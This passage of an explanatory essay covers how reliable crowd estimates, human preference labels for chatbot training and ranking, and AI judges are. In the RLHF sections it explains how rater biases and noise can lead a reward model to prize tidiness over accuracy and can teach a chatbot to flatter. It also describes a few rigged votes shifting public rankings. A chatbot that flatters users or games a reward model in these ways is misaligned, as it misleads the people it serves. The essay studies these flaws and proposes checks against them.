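The results also differ less than the conclusions do. Lorenz and colleagues reported a slight fall in the group's error, especially when students saw the average. They attributed this fall to the arithmetic mean, which was much too high on these questions and so pulled the mostly low guesses up towards the truth.

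The 10% drop in error in Becker's study matters because asking more people could not have achieved much of it. With 40 people, chance alone gives the mean a typical error of 1/√40, or 0.16 standard deviations, but the average error before people saw each other's guesses was 0.69 standard deviations. Most of that was shared bias, and social influence reduced some of it. But the usual margin of error depends on the spread of the answers, so it would have shrunk by 43%, far more than the actual error did.

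Whether group members should have equal influence on each other depends on how their first guesses are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Groups did better with equal influence when the first guesses were roughly symmetrical, but better with some people having more influence than others when there was a long tail of high guesses. A few huge guesses can dominate a simple average, and a person picked at random to have more influence is unlikely to have made one of them. Taking the median or the geometric mean of independent guesses also reduces the effect of huge guesses, and doesn't depend on who has more influence.

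Discussion may help more than collecting numbers alone, because people can explain their reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people first answered alone and then agreed on answers in small groups. Averaging the answers of a few groups was more accurate than averaging many individual answers. But *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that sharing answers works badly where a group most needs help, on questions that people are likely to get confidently wrong.

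It is therefore best to collect everyone's answers privately first. People can then see each other's answers or talk, and answer again. The researcher can compare the two sets, and still has the independent answers if the discussion goes badly. After a discussion, the members of a group no longer count as independent judges, so the researcher should calculate the margin of error from differences between groups.

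### Testing the finished answer

A common check, called a split-half test, is to divide the judges into two halves at random, calculate the group answer for each half, and see whether the results match. If people talked to each other, each discussion group should stay together in one half. Otherwise, the halves may match only because their members influenced each other.

The test measures repeatability and nothing else. Imagine that 1,000 people estimate the calories in six meals, and that they share the belief that healthy-looking food has few calories:

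| Meal | True calories | First half's average | Second half's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad with cheese and dressing | 900 | 420 | 430 |
| Muesli with nuts | 800 | 380 | 390 |
| Large smoothie | 700 | 310 | 300 |
| Two slices of pizza | 600 | 720 | 710 |
| Burger | 550 | 790 | 800 |
| Doughnut | 300 | 520 | 510 |

The two halves never differ by more than 10 calories, and their averages correlate at 0.998. Yet the combined estimates are off by 310 calories on average, and their correlation with the true values is −0.44. Someone using them to choose lighter meals would do worse than by choosing at random. Both halves hold the belief that the crowd shares, so a larger crowd would make them agree more closely without making the estimates more accurate.

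Questions with known answers test accuracy directly. If a laboratory had measured even three of these meals, the problem would have been obvious. The errors on known questions also show whether the estimates can be corrected. Here the estimates are 118 calories too low on average, but adding 118 to each would make the errors for the pizza, burger and doughnut larger. The researcher would need separate corrections for meals that look healthy and meals that don't.

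Known-answer questions should resemble the real ones, and judges shouldn't be able to tell them apart. Such questions are hard to find because the ones with established answers are often easy. A short test is also weak evidence, since a group that gets 30 out of 30 right could still be wrong on as many as 10% of similar questions.

If the correct answers aren't known, the researcher can ask the same questions of people recruited in a different way, who are likely to make different mistakes. If a group of dietitians estimates that the salad has 850 calories and the public says 425, at least one group has a large shared bias, though the comparison doesn't show which. On a question of value, such a gap may be only a difference of opinion.

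Agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than disagreement. In Prelec's study of art prices, gallery professionals and students with no training in art both put too many works in the cheaper categories. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of them recognised this only 10% of the time. Both groups seem to have relied on the same belief that expensive works are rare, so asking the second group would not have exposed the error.

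Rewording a question can also reveal a shared error. Becker asked some groups what percentage of the people in a photograph were wearing hats, and others what percentage were not. The two answers should add up to 100%. If one group says 30% and the other says 55%, the total is 15 points short, so at least one of the answers is wrong by 7.5 points or more. But the total can also be 100% when both answers are wrong, for example if the groups say 40% and 60% when the truth is 20% and 80%.

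Gorbett and colleagues developed this check for statements that are true or false. They gave pairs of language models opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so when two models both accept both, they share an error that can be found without an answer key. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It can't catch the rest, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one are answering consistently.

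## Using people's judgements to train and compare AI systems

Companies that build chatbots collect very large numbers of people's judgements. They show a person two AI outputs for the same request and record which one the person thinks is better. This record is called a preference label. Developers train new systems on these labels, and public websites use them to rank existing systems.

### From a choice to a score

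To train a chatbot on preference labels, developers first build a reward model, a second AI system that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

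P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When each pair has only one or two labels, the averaging happens mostly across thousands of pairs, and the reward model learns whatever the preferred answers have in common.

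Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request and vote between two systems' answers, ranks the systems using the same formula, with one score for each system instead of one for each answer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes one system's score at 1,114 and measures the others relative to it. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so the site counts each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss.

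Training or comparing AI systems doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice, and raters rarely do. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated judgements needed to check consistency. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported self-agreement, over half of them on machine translation. Most of the papers that gave enough detail had repeated the items within a single session, when people could still remember their answers.

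Developers have more often reported how often different judges agree than how often the same judge gives the same answer twice. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists some early agreement rates of 73% to 77% for summaries of texts and 63% for the AI company Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. As with the English screening records, we can't tell from these figures whether two raters disagreed because they wanted different things or because one of them judged inconsistently.

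### Retests of AI ratings

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports the most direct retest of preferences between chatbot answers. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each, one written with access to notes about their lives and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first rated it "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (58.6%).

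The 68.0% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if all 75 judgements were independent, and the margin is probably wider because they came from only ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so chance could explain it. Some people may also have remembered their answers from three days earlier, which would raise the 68.0%. Some of those who didn't choose their original side again may have moved only to "about the same".

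The researchers nevertheless trained their main model only on the strong preferences, which were 291 of the 673 definite choices that had passed their quality checks. Discarding the rest removed a lot of data on the evidence of 75 repeats. If the two rates are right, the earlier formula for choice probability implies that people have about a 71% chance of reporting their usual side when the preference is slight, and 85% when it is strong. Under the weighting formula in the previous section, a slight preference should then get about half the weight of a strong one.

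The evidence for images comes from one person. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes automated scorers for how well AI images portray disabled communities. A representative of each community rated the training images from 1 to 5. One representative rated some images again six months later, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Most changes were of a single point. The researchers looked at examples where the rating had changed and thought that the images were clear enough, but that the rater had become more or less sensitive to mistakes in them. Each scorer learns from one person, so shifts in that person's standards affect the training data and aren't averaged out by other people's ratings.

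Abercrombie and colleagues ran a slightly larger retest, in which 16 people labelled 50 text items on each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and repeated the work two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time, and each person's rate was between 67.5% and 81.5%. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the rate for ordinary items would probably be higher. The study is only a rough guide to how consistently people choose between AI outputs, because it didn't test those choices.

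Changing the format of the question can also change the label a person gives. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers or said that neither was better. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time (kappa 0.50). Two different people who both used the paired format agreed 59% of the time (kappa 0.40).

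Most of those changes were mild. In about 28% of cases, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two methods favoured opposite answers in only 12%. The study can't separate occasion noise from the effect of the format. Agreement between judges was about the same whether they chose between two answers or scored them one at a time, so the study also doesn't support the common belief that choosing produces better data.

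### What the noise costs

Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A, and that each person reports their own preference with probability 0.8. A gets votes from most of its own supporters and from some of B's:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

A still wins, but with 62% of the vote instead of 70%. The lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so a study needs more people to detect it. The number of raters at which the 95% margin of error just excludes a tie is

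n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is A's share of the vote. For p = 0.70 this gives about 20 raters, and for p = 0.62 about 63, roughly three times as many.

A reporting probability of 0.8 corresponds to self-agreement of 68%, the figure in the October 2026 retest. But that assumes everyone is equally reliable. If some people are certain and others are close to tossing a coin, the same 68% can come from an average probability as low as 0.68, and the cost is then much higher:

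| Chance of reporting one's own preference | A's share of votes | Gap between fitted scores | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 70% | 0.85 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 62% | 0.49 | 63 |
| 0.68 | 57% | 0.29 | 180 |

A wins in all three rows, and enough raters will show it. This works only because A's supporters and B's supporters make mistakes equally often. Suppose instead that B is longer and looks more thorough, so that A's supporters report their real preference only 65% of the time, while B's supporters do so 95% of the time. A then gets 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.47 of the votes and loses, although 70% of people prefer it, and adding raters would only make this wrong result look more certain.

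Noise can also distort a reward model when it affects judgements of some qualities more than others. Suppose everyone wants answers to be both accurate and tidy. When two answers differ only in tidiness, people pick the tidy one 95% of the time. When they differ only in accuracy, people often miss the error, so they pick the accurate one only 60% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for tidiness and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 for accuracy. If the reward model adds the two together, a tidy answer with an error will outscore a messy answer without one, even if every rater cares more about accuracy.

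### Whether the labels are preferences at all

The calculations so far assume that each rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse's work and the psychology of constructed preferences to argue that many raters don't have one. They sort responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each.

| Type | What the rater is doing | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
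| Non-attitude | Answering because the task demands it, without any preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task or not paying attention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it, and keep real disagreements visible |

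Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated requests to an AI for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

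Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which one person had scored the same reply, from the same model to the same message, more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers counted as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

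In PluriHarms nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded requests. They judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In their own small survey, two of 15 people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

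To see whether inconsistency affects group answers, Ghafouri and colleagues first measured how inconsistent each rater was. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much a person's scores varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. On average, people's ratios were below 1.

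The more consistent half of the raters, those with the lower ratios, scored requests an average of 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases group answers towards leniency. They could not usefully predict who would be inconsistent from age, education, politics or personality, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting raters with particular traits of these kinds.

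### How far the evidence goes

The rates of 20% and 36% are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves, because the items compared were similar but not always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same reply. The other 71 involved different replies, which people were supposed to tell apart. The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs of requests differed in harmfulness, and in their later analysis they count a rater as consistent for scoring the worse request more than 15 points higher. Their published percentages imply that raters did this in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

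The 44 identical repeats avoid this problem, but they don't show how often people change their scores, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points. They would be about a tenth of all identical repeats if people gave steady scores in 400 others, but more than half if people did so in only 40, which would make most of the data suspect. The same exchange may also deserve different scores in different conversations, since a polite "You're welcome" is worth less after bad advice.

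Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases themselves, partly by type of content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so their finding that all 18 cases of generic content were non-attitudes largely follows from the method. Abercrombie and colleagues similarly asked two experts to label each of their text items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their labels did not explain which items got unstable answers.

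One researcher decided which PluriHarms requests were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed. The average score across all raters was 80 for one version of the reactor request and 65 for the other. Random inconsistency would not shift the average that much, so many people probably understood the two wordings differently. For a harmless pair of requests about the education of bank executives, only 5% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

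The ratio is an even weaker measure because it doesn't use repeated ratings. Suppose one rater gives 95 to all five requests about animal cruelty, while another gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as the requests become more graphic. The first rater looks perfectly consistent because their scores don't vary within the theme, while the second looks erratic even if they would give the same five scores next month. People who mark everything on a dangerous theme as harmful will therefore have low ratios and high harm scores, which could produce much of the reported link between consistency and strictness.

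For the same reason, the 18.6% doesn't show that the filter improved the verdicts. A changed verdict could be a correction or a new mistake, and nobody has established which requests are truly harmful. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, so a filter has to do better than random removal. In a simulation with five raters per request, using only the low-ratio half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only the high-ratio half changed it on 11.

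Some people give very different scores to identical or nearly identical content, but the standard datasets can't show how often this happens.

### Objections and replies

Statisticians can already allow for noisy raters, for example by giving each rater and each item its own noise level in the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but reply that such a model doesn't distinguish that person from someone who has no preference, or who follows the wording of the question. They are right, which is a good reason to repeat and reword questions, since no model can separate these cases using one label per item. Their further argument, that the noise tends towards leniency, depends on the doubtful ratio.

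Ghafouri and colleagues argue that systematic errors don't cancel in a large dataset, but they concede that nobody knows how common the problem is or how much it affects finished systems. Critics could still say that current training works well enough. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train simulated figures to stand, walk and run. They found that training only on examples with high agreement between judges did not meaningfully improve the results. However, judging a walking figure is much simpler than judging advice, and the filter did not measure whether each judge answered consistently.

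Carelessness might explain the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. But a rater can pass a check and stop reading ten minutes later, and a greeting scored at 10, 50 and 100 looks at least as much like carelessness as like a missing preference. The distinction matters because better pay or shorter sessions may reduce carelessness but won't give raters a preference they lack.

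Another objection is that human feedback will matter less as developers train systems on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is possible, but point out that people's judgements still guide safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Their reply on cost is the most convincing. In their example, repeating 5% of the labels in a 10,000-label project means collecting 500 more, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

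### Tastes that more raters can't remove

A reward model trained on perfectly consistent people would still learn their shared biases. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people score pairs of answers taken from PRISM conversations. About half read the answers, and the rest heard a computer voice speak them. Longer answers got higher scores, possibly because they were better. But the effect of length was about 40% larger for readers than for listeners, although the words were the same, so some of the readers' preference for length probably came from how the answers looked on the page. The evidence for this difference is not strong, since chance alone would produce one as large about 4.5% of the time.

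People also scored the second answer they saw slightly higher than the first. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise that averages out, but it doesn't remove the effect of length, because the same answer is longer for every rater.

High reliability doesn't rule out a shared bias, such as a preference for longer text. One reader's scores had a reliability of 0.24, and the average of about nine readers reached 0.74, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. But reliability counts any taste the readers share as part of the signal. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements inside chatbot answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 for its pooled preferences. Inconsistent individuals can therefore produce a very repeatable group answer, but the figures would be just as high if everyone had favoured the longer text.

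The readers and listeners in Broukhim's study also often preferred different answers. Each group's average scores were fairly reliable, but the two groups favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 requests, about what chance would produce. Many of the pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often when both had a clear favourite. Even so, a developer who trains a voice assistant on readers' labels may be optimising it for readers' preferences rather than those of the listeners who will use it.

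If raters like being flattered, the reward model will learn that preference in the same way, and the chatbot will learn to flatter. Researchers could check for this by having other people judge the same answers, since praise for somebody else probably has less appeal. To test for a preference for longer answers, they can pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see how often people prefer the padded version.

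### How few votes can reorder a ranking

Huang and colleagues tested public rankings by searching for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, they needed to drop only two of 57,477 votes. Their data come from when two versions of GPT-4 held the top places, so the result doesn't show who leads today, but many rankings use the same scoring method.

| Ranking | Results dropped to change the leader | Share of all results |
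|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Two votes could matter so much because surprising results have the most influence on scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, each vote pulls on a system's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability of winning. If a system with a 95% chance of winning loses, the vote pulls its score down by 0.95 units, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. In both of the dropped votes, the second-placed system had lost to one ranked below 40th. Routinely deleting such votes would be a mistake, because it would hide real failures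 by favoured systems.

Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their result mainly shows that the top two systems were practically tied. The basketball figures support this reading, because removing 17 of 109,892 games also changes the top team, even though game results don't depend on anyone's opinion. Close competitors take many votes to separate. If one system truly wins 51% of its direct contests with another, showing this takes about 9,600 votes between the two.

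MT-bench's ranking was much less sensitive to dropping votes. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compared only six systems, so the gaps between them may have been wider. Some sites allow for uncertainty by ranking systems on confidence intervals instead of single scores, which lets close systems share a place. This is better practice, but Huang and colleagues still found cases where dropping a small fraction of votes meant the leading system no longer held first place alone.

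Careless and dishonest votes can also distort rankings. Huang and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two systems by up to five places, and another in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Far fewer rigged votes are needed because they all push the ranking in the same direction, while random votes mostly narrow the gaps between systems.

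### A checklist for collecting labels

- Decide how people will use the system, and collect judgements in that form. If they will listen to the answers, have raters listen too.
- Say what "better" means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and comforting to another, and a retest won't reveal this because each may apply their own meaning consistently.
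- Leave out greetings and other exchanges that nobody has views about, or ask only whether the reply is acceptable.
- Use separate scores where pairs are hard to compare. The community representatives struggled to choose between an image that infantilised a disabled person and one that left out the disability.
- Let people say "about the same" or "can't judge", and record how strong each preference is. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between human raters set a tie against a definite choice, so count these separately from reversals.
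- Shuffle which answer comes first, and record the order.
- Repeat a random 5% to 8% of the items, ideally about three weeks later, without telling raters which they are. Report the result for the whole group. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats for judging an individual, but with 20 repeats a person whose true rate is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%.
- Reword some items without changing their meaning, and have several people confirm that the meaning is the same.
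- Include pairs with a known right answer, such as a correct reply and a longer one with a factual error.
- Before removing any raters, compare the effect with removing the same number at random, and check on the known answers that the filter improves accuracy.
- For a ranking, publish intervals, let close systems share a place, and report how few votes would change the leader.
- Release the individual labels with anonymous rater numbers, dates and repeats, so that other people can check the consistency of the data for themselves.

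## Using AI judges in place of people

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. It is cheap and fast, and has no memory of its earlier answers. The AI simulations of survey respondents described earlier repeated their answers much more often than the people they imitated, but many AI judges are inconsistent too. Even a perfectly consistent judge can make the same error every time.

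### Why an AI judge changes its answer

A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an AI judge has a 70% chance of answering "A" and a 30% chance of answering "B", two runs will match 58% of the time, by the same formula as for people. Judges that write out their reasoning first can vary more, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument. Researchers can turn off this randomness so that the model always picks the most probable word.

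The order of the options also matters. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well 19 models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Each model gave the probability that one proposal was better than another. The researchers then measured how far that probability moved, on average, when they asked again and when they swapped the two proposals:

| Model | Asked again, same order (points) | Order swapped (points) |
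|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 16 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 24 |

The change after a swap includes ordinary random variation, so only the excess over the middle column comes from position. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had no excess, while GPT-5.6 Luna's change was more than double its middle-column figure.

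The wording of the instructions can also affect how often an AI judge agrees with people. Opus 5 agreed with the researchers' labels on 51% of pairs when told to predict a particular researcher's choice, and on 62% when asked for its own judgement. Fable 5 agreed on 60% either way. The comparison used only 92 pairs, so part of Opus 5's 11-point difference could be chance.

Running the same prompt on an AI judge several times shows only the effect of sampling. The order and wording stay fixed, so they influence every run in the same way, and their effect looks like a steady opinion. A retest therefore has to vary both, as a retest of people does.

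### Why self-agreement differs so much between studies

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models three times each on identical prompts. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The researchers measured how consistently each model agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two sets of answers. An alpha of 0.8 is conventionally considered good.

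| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Two of its runs chosen at random would therefore agree between 61% and 74% of the time, depending on how often all three runs differed. People who compared chatbot answers twice, three days apart, chose the same one 68% of the time. The tasks were different, but Qwen 3 was not clearly more consistent than a person.

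Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had a much steadier judge. They used the model Gemma 4 to score the quality of messages in 391 group discussions about US policy, with three runs per message, and the runs correlated at about 0.95. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to the gap:

- **The score.** Li and colleagues added up seven sub-scores, such as how well a message justified its position and how much respect it showed for counterarguments. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a total of seven similar sub-scores can correlate at 0.95 between runs even if each one correlates at only 0.73.
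- **The material.** Discussion messages range from brief agreement to full arguments, while two competent chatbots often give answers of similar quality. As with people, the same amount of noise gives a lower correlation when the items are more alike.
- **The instructions.** A coding scheme that defines each score leaves less to decide than a request to pick the better conversation.
- **The model.** Gemma 4 is newer, and it reasoned at length before scoring. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, the newest model was also the most consistent.

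Neither study changed these one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. A self-agreement figure applies only to the combination of judge, task and scoring method that produced it, and a researcher who changes any of them should measure it again.

### Steady scores that are still wrong

Random variation between runs is the easiest fault to fix. If we treat Qwen 3's alpha of 0.56 as the reliability of one run, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.79 for the average of three runs and 0.93 for ten. But accuracy improves much less. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the accuracy of one run, a majority vote over three runs, and a run with sampling turned off on the summaries, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

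| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting added between 1 and 3 points. Turning sampling off makes a judge give the same answer every time, but all three judges were slightly less accurate that way. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off harms performance, although each loss was no larger than the usual variation between runs. The table at least shows that perfect consistency did not improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 went from very inconsistent to perfectly consistent and still got about four in ten summaries wrong.

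Pooling repeated runs of one model, like pooling one person's repeated answers, removes sampling noise but leaves bias. Such bias could have affected Li and colleagues' experiment, which tested whether chatting with an AI before a discussion improves the discussion. The same model, Gemma 4, was both the chatbot and the judge. People who had just talked to Gemma may have picked up phrases or habits of argument that Gemma scores highly, which would raise their scores in all three runs. Li and colleagues report a modest improvement of about 0.3 standard deviations, so even a small bias of this kind would matter.

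They compared the scores with those of a second model, and people checked 108 randomly chosen messages. Agreement was good overall, but about 36 messages from each of the three experimental conditions are too few to rule out a small bias in favour of one condition. A better test would be to score all the discussions again with an unrelated model and see whether the improvement remains.

### How many judges a panel of models is worth

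Using several different models can reduce bias if they make different mistakes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much models' choices overlap. Models chose between two research directions in each of 80 pairs, and the study classified each choice as matching the authors' own, diverging from it, or unstable. On average, two models' choices fell into the same class on 61.9% of pairs, and both diverged on 15.6%.

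These two numbers limit how independent the models can be. Where two models fall into different classes, at most one of them diverges. The average model therefore diverges on at most 15.6% + 38.1%/2, or about 34.7% of pairs. If the models were independent, two of them would then both diverge on 0.347², or 12%, which is less than the 15.6% observed. A lower rate of divergence would imply an even stronger correlation. The earlier formula for the effective number of judges gives:

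| How often each model diverges | Both diverge, if independent | Implied correlation | Worth of five models | Worth of unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0.31 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 34.7% (the maximum) | 12% | 0.16 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

On this evidence, a panel of five models is equivalent to about two or three independent judges, and adding more such models can't raise that above about six. These estimates are rough because they come from one task with 80 pairs, and because a model's answer can differ from the authors' without being wrong.

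Nearly all models share some biases, which can make a panel of them less accurate than random guessing. Baig and colleagues told the models to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models agreed with the researchers 36% of the time or less. These models came from eight companies, and their written justifications often relied on how well each proposal fitted the question. When the researchers hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points. Most models judge these pairs wrongly when the question is visible, so adding more models to a vote would make the result more likely to be wrong.

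Models may also share a tendency to be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 leading models judge whether research proposals use sound methods. A summary of the benchmark describes a persistent bias towards optimism.

### Models against experienced researchers

The main result of *TASTE* is a comparison between models and people. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, used a 1 to 5 scale to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals when one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident, and they used that researcher's preference as the label.

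On the resulting 92 pairs, Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models scored between 41% and 59%, and the average of all 19 models was about 52%.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would typically score within about 5 points of 50%, and the best of 19 such guessers would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It also rose from 46% to 58% when the model scored proposals one at a time, although both tests used the same pairs.

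Models that did well on other tasks did not always score well here. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but matched the labels only 51% and 48% of the time.

One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The models also had no discussion stage. The scoring method may matter too. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgements about experiments against the experiments' outcomes instead of human labels, and its best model beat the experts. The two tests measure different kinds of judgement, so their results don't contradict each other.

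### What the human figure of 77% means

Each label is one researcher's opinion, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that experienced researchers are wrong about a quarter of the time. Suppose each researcher independently has the same probability q of taking the side most researchers would take. The earlier formula gives 77% agreement between two researchers when q is about 0.87. About 12 of the 92 labels would then be on the minority side, and a model that always took the majority side would score about 87%.

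The labels are probably more reliable than that, because Baig and colleagues selected them for confidence and a wide gap in scores, then compared them with the answers of other researchers, who could have any level of confidence. If 95% of the labels match the majority view, the other researchers need to match it only 80% of the time to produce the same 77%. A model that always matched the majority view could then score 95%, so the human figure is not a ceiling for models.

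Errors in the labels also don't explain why the models score lower than the researchers. If 87% of labels match the majority view, a model that scores 60% against the labels matches the majority view about 64% of the time. The same correction raises the researchers' score by more, from 77% to 87%, so the gap between them and the model grows. In line with this calculation, Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the researchers outside the original discussion agreed with the label.

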